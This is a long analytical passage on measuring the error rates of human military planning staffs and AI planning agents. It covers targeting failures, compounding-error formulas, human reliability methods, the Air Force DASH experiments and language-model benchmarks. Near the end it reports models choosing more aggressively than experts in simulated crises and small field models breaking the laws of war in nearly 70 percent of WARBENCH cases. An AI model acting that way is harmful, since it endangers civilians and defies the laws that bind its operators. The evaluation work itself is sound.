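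People also dispute whether "error" is the right word. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, did not verify it adequately, and acted recklessly. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's phrase "beyond mere negligence". The State Department said that it did not find the report credible, and President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose. The dispute is partly about law, but it also affects how to prevent such strikes. Better data would have helped if officials didn't know that the entry was old. If they had seen the alerts and went ahead, they already had the warning, and someone needed the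 authority to hold the target back.

### Checks that share a data source

The 1999 strike on the embassy in Belgrade and the 2026 strike on the school in Minab closely resemble each other. The embassy's record was three years out of date, and the school's was about ten. Both targets went through more than one review, but reviewers were largely comparing the record with itself, so they could have been careful and still approved the strike.

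If three reviewers each catch 90 percent of wrong targets and work from separate information, a wrong target gets past all three about once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all consult the same database and the database is wrong about the target, all three will miss the error, and so will a fourth reviewer who uses that database. Most real checks fall between these extremes, and the next section gives a formula for dependent errors that covers them.

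Even the stronger checks at Minab seem to have depended on the old entry. Albergotti describes a review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when people look over each target and send anything odd for detailed image analysis. But a reviewer who believed the building belonged to a military base would have seen nothing odd about it. Military lawyers also review the list, and they would have removed the building if it had been labeled a school.

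The planner at Belgrade made a new mistake about where his target was, which an accurate embassy record would have exposed. The Minab entry seems to have been right originally and became wrong when the site changed. A reviewer might find the Belgrade error by asking how the planner got the coordinates. The Minab entry would pass that test, so the reviewer would also need to ask when someone last looked at the site.

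Information that would have stopped both strikes existed outside the system. Diplomats had visited the embassy, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. So a second check is much more useful if it uses a different source, even a crude one.

An officer who approves an agent's targets by looking them up in the database the agent used repeats the mistake of the 1999 review. Several agents checking each other's work from one set of files would make the same mistake faster. Planting a wrong crossing rate in the engineers' report, as suggested earlier, tests whether an agent notices a contradiction in front of it. To test for the Minab error, the evaluator instead gives the agent and the human staff a consistent but outdated file, puts the correction somewhere they can reach but have no instruction to look, and records who checks. The log should also note the source and date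 behind every check.

### What known failures leave out

All four cases are here because they ended badly. They belong in the numerator of an error rate, and nobody knows the denominator.

The Minab campaign shows how hard it is to calculate a human error rate. The Intercept (2026) reports that in May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told senators there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. That is a rate of 0.007 percent, which looks very low. But several munitions may be used on one target, and Cooper counted investigations, not errors. One official quoted in the same article spoke of hundreds of cases from Iran, and another said the command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. With so few people looking, a low count is weak evidence of few errors. The UN mission also attributes a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd to the United States,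 which denies it.

The error rate implied by the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade depends on which targets are counted. The embassy was the only target in the campaign that the CIA had proposed on its own, so the agency's error rate was 100 percent (1 of 1). Among the hundreds of targets that NATO struck, the same mistake gives a rate of a fraction of a percent, and neither rate would help predict whether the next target would be a mistake.

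Studying only failures also distorts what seems to cause them. Somebody had doubts before Arnhem, Belgrade and Minab, but that doesn't show that overruling doubts usually leads to disaster. Suppose that staffs issue 1,000 plans, 300 of them over somebody's objection. Ten plans fail, and eight of those had drawn an objection. A study of the failures alone would find that 80 percent followed an ignored warning, yet 292 of the 300 plans with ignored warnings (97 percent) did not fail. The warnings are still informative, because plans with an objection failed about nine times as often as the rest (2.7 percent against 0.3). But a commander who stopped for every objection would have halted 300 plans to prevent eight failures. For Minab, nobody has said how many other entries carried the same alert. If thousands did, the people who skipped this one may have been skipping such alerts routinely.

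Hindsight makes the errors look plainer than they were. In experiments published in 1975 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned how it ended rated that ending as more likely, and mostly did not realize that knowing it had influenced them. Gavin's story about the landing fields reached the public decades after everyone knew what had happened at Arnhem. In another well-known story about Arnhem, a general dismissed his intelligence officer's aerial photographs of German tanks. The historian Sebastian Ritchie later studied a surviving picture and concluded that the tanks were old models, probably from a training unit rather than the SS divisions. The general may still have been wrong to discount the threat, but the photograph was weaker evidence of it than the story suggests.

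A reviewer who knows how an operation turned out can't easily say what a competent officer would have corrected at the time. To avoid this, reviewers could mark a mixture of orders from failed and successful operations, with names and places changed, before learning which operations failed.

Successful operations belong in the mixture because bad plans can succeed. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, some units carried tourist maps, and the planners did not know that many of the American students the troops were sent to protect lived at a second campus. Soldiers learned this from students at the first campus. The invasion still succeeded within days, against a much weaker opponent. Missing the second campus was the same kind of fault as missing the embassy, but a collection of famous disasters would leave it out because the operation succeeded.

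The cases are still good evidence of what can go wrong and how bad it can be. A reviewer who has read them knows to ask how many spares a plan needs and how old its data are. A severe error calls for a stricter standard than a trivial one, but a simple tally would count a misnumbered annex and a school on a target list as one defect each.

Estimating how often the kind of error behind Minab occurs would require checking target entries that have not led to a disaster. The Defense Intelligence Agency could draw 500 entries at random from its target database and have analysts compare each one with new imagery and public records. If 15 no longer matched what was on the ground, the error rate would be 3 percent, and an agent could check the same 500 entries.

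## Estimating how errors compound across steps

If 3 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong, a planner who uses one entry will probably get a correct one, but a planner who uses fifty has a 78 percent chance of including at least one bad target. Errors compound across the steps of a staff plan in much the same way. An evaluator may know how often human plans fail and want the error rate per step, or know an agent's error rate per step and want to estimate how often its plans will fail. The same formula works for both conversions.

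### From steps to plans and back

Suppose a plan takes n steps, the planner makes an error at each step with probability p (the raw error rate), and the staff catches and fixes a share r of those errors before the order goes out. The per-step error rate, meaning the chance that a step adds a fault that nobody corrects, is then p(1 − r). If errors at different steps are independent, and a single surviving error makes the plan unsatisfactory, then

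chance of a clean plan = (1 − p(1 − r))^n

For example, if a brigade staff plans a river crossing in 20 steps, makes errors in 10 percent of them and catches half of those errors, its rate of uncaught errors is 5 percent per step. The chance that a plan has no uncaught errors is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so about 64 percent of such plans would fail.

In 1992, analysts rated 64 percent of division and corps plans unsatisfactory, though the origins of that figure are poorly documented. The table gives the raw per-step error rate that would produce this failure rate, which is 1 − 0.36^(1/n) for a plan with n steps. Every entry is calculated from the 64 percent figure, and nobody has measured any of them.

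| Steps in the plan | Raw error rate if nobody catches errors | If the staff catches half | If the staff catches 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 27% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 49% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The number of steps is partly the evaluator's choice. The engineer's estimate of the crossing rate could count as one step or as four (measuring the current, surveying the banks, counting the rafts and doing the sum). If the estimate is wrong 10 percent of the time, each of the four smaller steps has an error rate of about 2.6 percent, even though the engineer is no more accurate. A per-step rate therefore can't be interpreted without a list of the steps.

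The 64 percent is also uncertain. If it comes from only 20 plans, the interval of 41 to 85 percent given earlier implies a per-step error rate between 2.6 and 9 percent, assuming 20 steps and no recovery. If the number of steps could also range from 10 to 50, and the staff could catch between none and half of its errors, the observation is consistent with raw per-step error rates from about 1 to 35 percent.

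The formula also assumes that a single surviving error makes a plan fail. If the analysts in 1992 failed a plan only for two or more such errors, the per-step error rate for a 20-step plan would be about 11 percent instead of 5.

Steps are unlikely to be equally risky either. Suppose six of the seven steps of the military decision-making process each add a fault 5 percent of the time and the wargame adds one 51 percent of the time. The plan failure rate is again 64 percent. An agent that reduced the wargame's fault rate to 5 percent would cut the plan failure rate to 30 percent, while an agent that did any one of the other steps perfectly would cut it only to 62 percent. An average per-step rate doesn't show this difference, which matters when deciding which steps to hand over.

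### Errors that somebody catches

In the 20-step example, catching three quarters of errors instead of half would reduce the share of plans that fail from 64 percent to 40, the same effect as halving the raw error rate. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), teaches that people correct many potentially serious errors themselves and that colleagues or safety systems catch others.

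Nobody seems to have measured what share of errors planning staffs catch. The research summaries in Fallesen's review suggest that it is often low unless somebody makes time for checking. Most of the student groups that Lussier, Solick and Keene tested on the VARWARS budget problem did not check for errors. Shaw and Powell, who watched a division staff in a command post exercise in the late 1980s, found that it rarely looked at the battle from the enemy's side, estimated its chance of success or planned how to observe the enemy's response. Any of these steps could have exposed a bad assumption.

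Better planners probably recover from more of their errors. MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty gave 26 officers tactical problems set in the Persian Gulf and had retired generals judge the plans. The stronger planners identified more potential problems, wrote contingencies into their plans and were less confident of the outcome.

Differences between staffs make an average recovery share misleading. Suppose half of all staffs catch 90 percent of their errors and the other half catch 10 percent. With a 10 percent raw error rate and 20 steps, 52 percent of plans would fail, but the formula gives 64 percent if it uses the average recovery share of 50 percent.

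An evaluator can estimate r by logging errors when they appear and again when somebody fixes them, but the log misses errors that nobody notices. The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can estimate the total, including those errors. Two reviewers read the same set of orders separately. If one finds 30 defects, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. Between them the reviewers found 38, so about 12 remain undetected. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same things.

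The formula simplifies planning by treating it as a line of separate steps. Powell and Schmidt recorded two Army War College students, both colonels, thinking aloud as they planned for a corps. The colonels broke the problem into parts, criticized what they had, repaired it and went back to redefine the parts. They developed at most two plans, and the second was a revision of the first that, as they recognized, broke the guidance they had been given. An observer would struggle to count their steps or to tell which corrections were recoveries and which were ordinary planning. The formula is more reliable for finished products, such as the crossing rate or the timeline, which an evaluator can check one at a time.

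### Borrowing rates from human reliability analysis

Engineers who assess nuclear plants also lack counts of human errors, so they use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to make mistakes in tasks that haven't been observed often enough to count them. These methods give a second estimate of per-step error that doesn't depend on the 1992 figures.

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The standard account is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in final form in 1983. Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983) explains how to apply the method. The analyst breaks a job into steps and gives each one a nominal error probability, the chance of error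 under ordinary conditions. The analyst then adjusts this probability for stress and other influences, dependence between steps, and the chance of recovery.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1985, starts from nine types of task and applies multipliers for up to 38 unfavorable conditions. Each multiplier is a maximum, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies. Time pressure multiplies the error probability by up to 11, so at half strength the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The third method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), divides all work into diagnosis and action and adjusts for eight factors. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of SPAR-H's numbers to THERP's tables.

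| Method | Nominal error probability | Time pressure | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.001 for a step in a short written procedure, 0.003 in a long one | Diagnosing a plant fault: 0.001 within an hour, 0.01 within 30 minutes, 0.1 within 20 | No separate factor; responding to alarms goes from 0.001 for three at once to 0.005 for six |
| HEART | 0.16 for a complex task that needs comprehension and skill; 0.02 for a routine, practiced one | Up to ×11 | No general multiplier; mostly reflected in the type of task |
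| SPAR-H | 0.01 for diagnosis, 0.001 for action | ×10 if time is barely adequate | ×2 if moderate, ×5 if high |

THERP, SPAR-H and HEART disagree widely when applied to staff work. Suppose an engineer has an hour to estimate the crossing rate. If this counts as a diagnosis, the error probability is 0.001 in THERP and 0.01 in SPAR-H with nominal time. If it counts as a complex task in HEART, the probability is 0.16. In a plan with 20 such steps and no recovery, these probabilities would give failure rates of 2, 18 and 97 percent. Some of the gap comes from the analyst's choices. An analyst who classed the hour as "extra time" would also get 0.001 from SPAR-H, but this agreement would not be independent confirmation, because SPAR-H's time values come from THERP.

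An analyst can also choose inputs that reproduce the 1992 figure of 64 percent. SPAR-H gives a highly complex diagnosis an error probability of 0.05, and at that rate 64 percent of 20-step plans would fail. The match means little, because the analyst chose both the complexity rating and the number of steps. Rating the same work "moderately complex" would lower the failure rate to 33 percent. Keeping the high rating and adding "barely adequate time" would raise the error probability to 0.5 per step, and almost every plan would fail.

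The evidence for the handbook's error probabilities is thin. Bell and Swain write that most of them are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty bounds are subjective. Most of the probabilities are for people following rules. There was little information on errors in interpretation or decision-making, the activities that make up much of staff planning. The probabilities also assume trained people with at least six months in the job and no unusual stress, so they don't fit a staff on the third night of an exercise.

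Boring and Blackman acknowledge that SPAR-H's developers filled gaps with expert judgment, and that the factors may not multiply as the method assumes. THERP's error probability for diagnosis under extreme stress is 0.25, while SPAR-H's is 0.05. The NRC has since gathered human error data into the 27 tables of IDHEAS-DATA. Only one table covers the combined effect of several factors, although hurried, tired staffs usually face several at once.

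HEART has had the most thorough recent review, although one of the reviewers, Williams, invented the method. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions and multipliers unchanged, in some cases only because they found no new evidence. They raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 and the one for lost sleep from 1.1 to 1.2 for every 24 hours awake. SPAR-H's nearest equivalent, "degraded fitness," multiplies errors by 5.

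Direct tests of accuracy are rarer. In a study Barry Kirwan and colleagues published in 1997, 30 assessors used THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate 30 error probabilities for which the researchers had real data. About 72 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough to find the weakest point in a power plant, but it is too loose for a planning baseline. A true error rate of 5 percent could be estimated at anywhere from 0.5 to 50 percent, and the estimated failure rate for 20-step plans would then be anywhere from about 10 percent to nearly 100.

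The multipliers may be more useful than the nominal values. HEART and SPAR-H both raise the error rate about tenfold under severe time pressure, and THERP raises it by the same factor when the time for a diagnosis falls from 30 minutes to 20. The three sources are only partly independent, and none is based on studies of planning staffs. Still, they are a good reason to give the human staff and the agent's supervisors the same deadline in a test, and to record how long each took.

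### When one error makes the next more likely

Errors on a staff often come in groups. An officer who misreads the situation at one step may carry the misreading into the next, and a tired officer may make several unrelated mistakes in an hour. THERP allows for this by raising the error probability of a step when the step before it has failed. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence based on how closely the two steps are related in function, place and time. The table gives the formulas for the second step's error probability after a first error, where k is its ordinary error probability. The third column shows the results for a step with a 5 percent chance of error. The fourth column covers the earlier case of three reviewers who each miss 10 percent of wrong targets, with the same level of dependence applied to each reviewer in turn, starting with the planner's original mistake.

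| Dependence | Probability of error after an error | If k is 5% | Wrong target gets past three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 10% | 0.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 19% | 1.2% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 53% | 17% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The reviews of the targets in Belgrade and Minab, where people largely compared a record with itself, belong near the bottom of the last column. Adding a fourth reviewer would change nothing at complete dependence, and at high dependence it would cut the share of wrong targets that get through from 17 to 9 percent. Moving the three existing reviewers from high to moderate dependence, for example by giving each a different source, would cut it to 1.2 percent.

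All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)k, where a, the weight given to complete dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these weights never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park tried to measure *a* from the mistakes of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent. The data are far too limited to replace THERP's weights. Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 students, and one of the two estimates of 100 percent comes from a single student who got both actions wrong. In all eight published pairs, at least one student failed both actions, so pairs that might have shown no dependence are missing.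 The calculation also assumes that a student would ordinarily fail the second action once in a thousand tries, which seems optimistic, since 6 to 33 percent of students failed the first. If the ordinary rate were 10 percent, the lowest estimate would fall from 20 percent to 11. The study is better evidence that dependence varies between tasks than that it is usually strong.

Dependence of this kind increases the number of errors in failed plans without changing the share of plans that fail. A clean plan contains no errors, so a higher chance of error after an error doesn't change the probability of a clean plan. With 20 steps, a 5 percent ordinary error rate and high dependence between neighboring steps, 64 percent of plans still fail, but the average number of errors per plan rises from 1.0 to 1.8. An evaluator who counted those errors would find a rate of 9 percent per step. Putting 9 percent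 into the compounding formula would wrongly predict that 85 percent of plans fail. Evaluators should therefore report the share of orders with no defects as well as the total number of defects.

Dependence reduces error recovery more. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors when working independently catches only 45 percent at THERP's high dependence level. For a staff with a 10 percent error rate per step before review, this raises the failure rate of a 20-step plan from 18 to 68 percent.

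### Comparing an agent with a staff

Per-step error rates are unreliable for comparing an agent with a staff because the two rarely take the same number of steps. An agent that leaves an uncorrected fault in 2 percent of its steps looks better than a staff that does so in 5 percent. The table shows how such rates affect whole plans, using invented rates and assuming that errors are independent.

| Planner | Steps taken | Uncorrected errors per step | Plans that fail |
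|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20 | 2% | 33% |
| Agent that works in more detail | 100 | 2% | 87% |
| Staff that does every step | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| Staff that skips 12 steps | 8 | 5% | 34% |

The staff that skips most of its steps fails about as often as the 20-step agent and much less often than the 100-step one, because it has fewer chances to err. This comparison favors the staff because it leaves out the gaps that the skipped steps created. If each skipped step leaves a gap that a reviewer would mark as a defect 5 percent of the time, the staff fails 64 percent of the time. If the 12 skipped steps were throw-away options and decision matrices that nobody needed, the staff fails 34 percent of the time. Reviewers need to read the orders to find out which case applies.

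An agent that takes 100 steps may spend 80 of them checking the other 20. A failed check leaves a fault in place but doesn't usually add a new one, so an evaluator who counts all 100 steps as chances to add a fault will predict far too many failures. The estimate should count only the steps that can put a fault into the order, including a check in which the agent "corrects" a crossing rate that was already right.

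If the agent takes 100 steps that can each add an error, it needs a per-step error rate of about 1 percent to match a human staff that makes errors in 64 percent of its plans. To make errors in no more than 10 percent of its plans, it needs a per-step rate of about 0.1 percent. An agent that makes errors on 2 percent of its steps would have to catch about 95 percent of them to reach that rate.

These calculations are only as accurate as the agent's measured error rate, which usually comes from a benchmark. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that flaws in such tests compound too. A test that loses 30 percent of its validity when its tasks are written, 20 percent when software stands in for the user and 25 percent in grading keeps at most 42 percent (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rule of thumb and warns that the true figure is lower if one company's models do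 all three jobs and share the same biases. A study Caban cites found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks, including a set of airline booking tasks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent.

Small mistakes in measuring the agent's per-step error rate matter more as plans get longer. If a lenient benchmark gives a rate of 2 percent when the true rate is 3 percent, the agent will fail on 46 percent of its 20-step plans instead of the expected 33. Running the agent on complete planning problems and counting the orders that fail avoids having to estimate failures from per-step rates. The per-step rates can then help locate where the failed orders went wrong.

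## Comparing planners and machines on the same problems

To count failed orders fairly, an evaluator has to give a human staff and an agent the same missions. The best-known public attempts at such a comparison are three experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In each sprint, programmers from the Air Force and several companies built software for one kind of decision, and the organizers compared it with people working unaided.

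| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Which weapon suits a target | Which sequence of actions solves the problem |
| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 Air Force | 6 companies, 1 Air Force | 6 companies, 1 Air Force |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | 10 options in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes |
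| Human accuracy | No figure published | No figure published | 48% of options viable |
| Software accuracy | Errors "on par" with people's | Errors similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid | 97% of the best tool's options viable |

### Errors on par with people's

Henley (2025) gives the Air Force's own account of the first sprint in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. American and Canadian battle managers ran a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as the people had alone. Colonel Christopher Cannon, whose team led the experiment, said that "machine answer errors were on par with human error".

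According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force presented this as more decisions with no loss of quality. The error rate may well have stayed the same, but as in the Staff College wargame, more output at the same error rate means more mistakes to catch. The Air Force published neither error rate, so "on par" could describe rates of 5 percent or 40 percent. Every crew also worked without the software first, so practice could explain part of the gain in speed.

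In the second sprint, battle managers had to choose weapons for a mission in which friendly aircraft entered enemy territory, attacked targets and left. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a reporter who watched part of the wargame, lists Army missile-defense batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber systems among the choices. Several battle managers found this hard. One sergeant said he didn't have the training to make full use of the other services' systems, so the people were working partly outside their jobs.

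Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, but the software ranked its options and a battle manager would look at only the top few. An evaluator therefore needs to know the share of top-ranked options that were valid, which the Air Force hasn't published.

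Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that a single change to the 70 percent tool's algorithm "would have" raised validity to more than 90 percent. That figure is an estimate, but if it is right, one fault caused at least two thirds of the bad options. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team running the sprints, gave an example of the kind of fault he meant. The software matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. A program with that gap will repeat the mistake on every cloudy target, while one battle manager may forget the cloud and the next remember it. So 6,000 options from one program are much closer to 20 tests than to 6,000. But a programmer can remove the fault from every future option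 at once, which no training course does for people.

The general was less positive than the press release. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported him saying that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. The software's error rate could still be at the human level if some of the human planners' options weren't viable either.

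### The 97 and 48 percent figures

The third sprint produced the numbers people quote. Its task was to write a "battle course of action", which here means a package of actions for one problem. A bomber strike might need refueling, jamming and reconnaissance in support, for instance, or a squadron might need a new base after damage to its own. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the result as 97 percent "viability and tactical validity" for the best tool and 48 percent for people, who typically took about 19 minutes. Operators from Britain joined the Americans and Canadians. (SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* dates the event to December, but an Air Force photograph of it is from September 24.)

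The comparison is between the best of seven tools and people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores inflates its score. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, 85 percent of each one's options were really viable, and the judges scored 20 options from each. The highest of the seven scores would then average about 95 percent. Luck of this sort can add about ten points, which can't explain a gap of 49 points, but the scores of the other six tools and of the best human crew are not public. Someone buying one of these tools would want to know whether the typical one scored 90 percent or 55 percent.

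The number of options that the judges scored is not public either, but the percentages imply a minimum. If each figure is a simple fraction of options, 97 percent requires at least 29 options (28 out of 29 is 96.6 percent) and 48 percent requires at least 21 (10 out of 21 is 47.6 percent). Even at those sizes, the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, running from 82 to 99.9 percent for the tool and from 26 to 70 percent for the people. The intervals treat every option as independent, which options from one crew on one problem probably aren't. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

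The conditions explain more of it. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the team, listed them himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The organizers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, gave them an hour, and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
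- The real data on weapons are classified, so everyone worked from unclassified approximations, which the operators had to learn from about 20 pages of briefing documents. People often forgot or misremembered them.
- The company whose tool scored 97 percent had prepared the briefing data beforehand. It had normalized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents into a form that its software could use.
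- Writing a course of action is one step of the 13 that the Air Force counts on the way to an executable plan.

The first two objections have a fair reply. As Breaking Defense points out, the tools had no staff college training or operations center experience either, and Ohlund said that both sides got the same documents. A commander who expects to fight with unfamiliar systems should care that people, unlike software, lose track of 20 new pages. But the "under one minute" figure excludes the time the company spent on the data, and the operators didn't get the cleaned-up version. A third group, made up of people working from the prepared data, would have shown how much of the gap came from the preparation.

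The scoring is the weakest part. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the options, so the service that ran the experiment also graded it. In an earlier experiment, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, members of the same team also assessed the software's speed, correctness and completeness. There is no published information on who the judges were in the third sprint, what they required of a "viable" option, how far they agreed, or whether they knew which options came from software. They could probably tell unless somebody rewrote the options in a common format. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions", meaning plans that needed finishing. Counting such plans as viable or not could change either score substantially.

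The third sprint is decent evidence that a good tool with well-prepared data beat these operators at this task in September 2025. The software has probably improved since then, so its 97 percent figure is mostly of historical interest. The human figure will stay relevant longer, and people will be tempted to reuse it.

The 48 percent of options that people got right in Las Vegas can't serve as the rate for a division staff's orders. A division staff has hours or days, specialists in each field, data on its own units, and a wargame and a rehearsal to catch mistakes. Its order also contains far more that can go wrong than a package for one strike. The 52 percent of options that failed in Las Vegas and the 64 percent of plans that analysts marked unsatisfactory in 1992 count different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. Human accuracy may not even have been steady across the three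 sprints. In the second, people made errors about as often as the software, and one tool that the organizers singled out for improvement was about 70 percent valid, so the people there may well have done better than 48 percent.

A commander may need only one viable option. If a crew writes three options and each independently has a 48 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 86 percent (1 − 0.52^3), but this is useful only if somebody can tell which options are viable.

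### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions for the first time, in an experiment called MASH. One program identified the possible actions, a second matched weapons to them and a third built the courses of action, with different companies' programs passing data to one another. Airmen and Space Force members worked as both operators and evaluators. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team a week earlier had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time.

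Errors should compound in a chain like this. If each of the three programs passes on a valid result 97 percent of the time and nobody corrects the rest, 91 percent of the final plans are sound. If each does so 70 percent of the time, only 34 percent are. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He gave no error rate for the chain or for the people.

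The Air Force ran another sprint in July 2026. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that compared aided and unaided runs in real time and showed the results to crews and developers. The service has published no accuracy figures from the sprint. Ohlund said that future experiments would pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like real planning, and they will make it harder to judge whether an answer is "viable".

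### Staff college and training center trials

Army trials come closer to the work of a planning staff, but they have been small. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that a conventional staff of 14 students at the Command and General Staff College and a team of two students with AI agents each carried out mission analysis. The agents had separate roles, such as preparing the intelligence picture or the final briefing. The conventional staff used seven times as many people, so even a tie on quality would be an important result. But with one team on each side, the result could depend on which two students were on the small team, much as group composition changed the scores in the VARWARS experiments. The design also can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of not having to coordinate 14 people.

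In the college's wargame of November 2025, officers who used the agent identified 40 percent more risks and branches than those who worked by hand, according to Small Wars Journal. They also played several times as many turns in the same afternoon, so they found fewer per turn, which suggests that the gain came from speed and not from sharper analysis. Senior observers thought the final plans were comparable to those of experienced theater headquarters. But the officers had corrected the agent's optimistic loss estimates and re-entered the context whenever the conversation outgrew its memory limit, so the plans were joint work and would have been different if the agent had worked alone.

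Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade describe, for the Modern War Institute at West Point, how they used AI throughout the planning process during a training rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center. In one case the staff talked through the plan for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed the conversation. Thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first-draft brigade order in the correct format. Because the officers had already done the thinking, this tested only the writing, which is only part of step 7 of the procedure. A fault in the order could come from the conversation, the transcription or the drafting, and an evaluator would need the transcript to tell which. A training rotation also has only one brigade staff, so nobody is available to write the same order by hand for comparison. Giving the transcript to a second group of officers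 would be an easy way to get that comparison.

Trials of this kind give people the software and leave the decision to them, and little is known about how this affects their judgment. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect on human thinking unexplored after several years of Army experiments.

### Language models and experts

Researchers outside the services have compared language models with people mostly on strategic choices. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through the same simulated US-China crisis. According to both *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) and Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Those models are long out of date, but the study had a human comparison group, which most later studies lack.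 Payne, for example, had newer models lead both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis, with no officers playing. Aggressiveness is not an error rate, because an aggressive choice may be right and experts disagree about which ones are. A finding more relevant to staff work is that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, can change a model's decision, so one run on one problem is a poor sample of an agent's behavior.

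Tests closer to tactical planning have tended not to include human planners. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and scored their choices of target, use of resources, timing and protection of their own force. Small models meant to run on computers in the field broke the laws of war in nearly 70 percent of cases. No officers answered the same questions, so the test gives no human rate for comparison.

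*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test for staff work. It covers mission analysis in the joint planning process, the counterpart of step 2 in the Army's procedure. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve staff documents, some of which contain unconfirmed reports or conflicting figures. They also wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for a good brief. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model graded them.

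The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Models did best on facts stated in a single document, where they passed 58 percent of the items, and worst on judgments that a planner has to infer, where they passed 33 percent. At least 60 percent of the failures were omissions. Each brief also contained three to five of the errors that the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The weakest areas were the commander's critical information requirements (31 percent) and decision points (38 percent), both of which concern what might happen next. Observers at Warfighter exercises criticize human staffs for much the same neglect of future operations.

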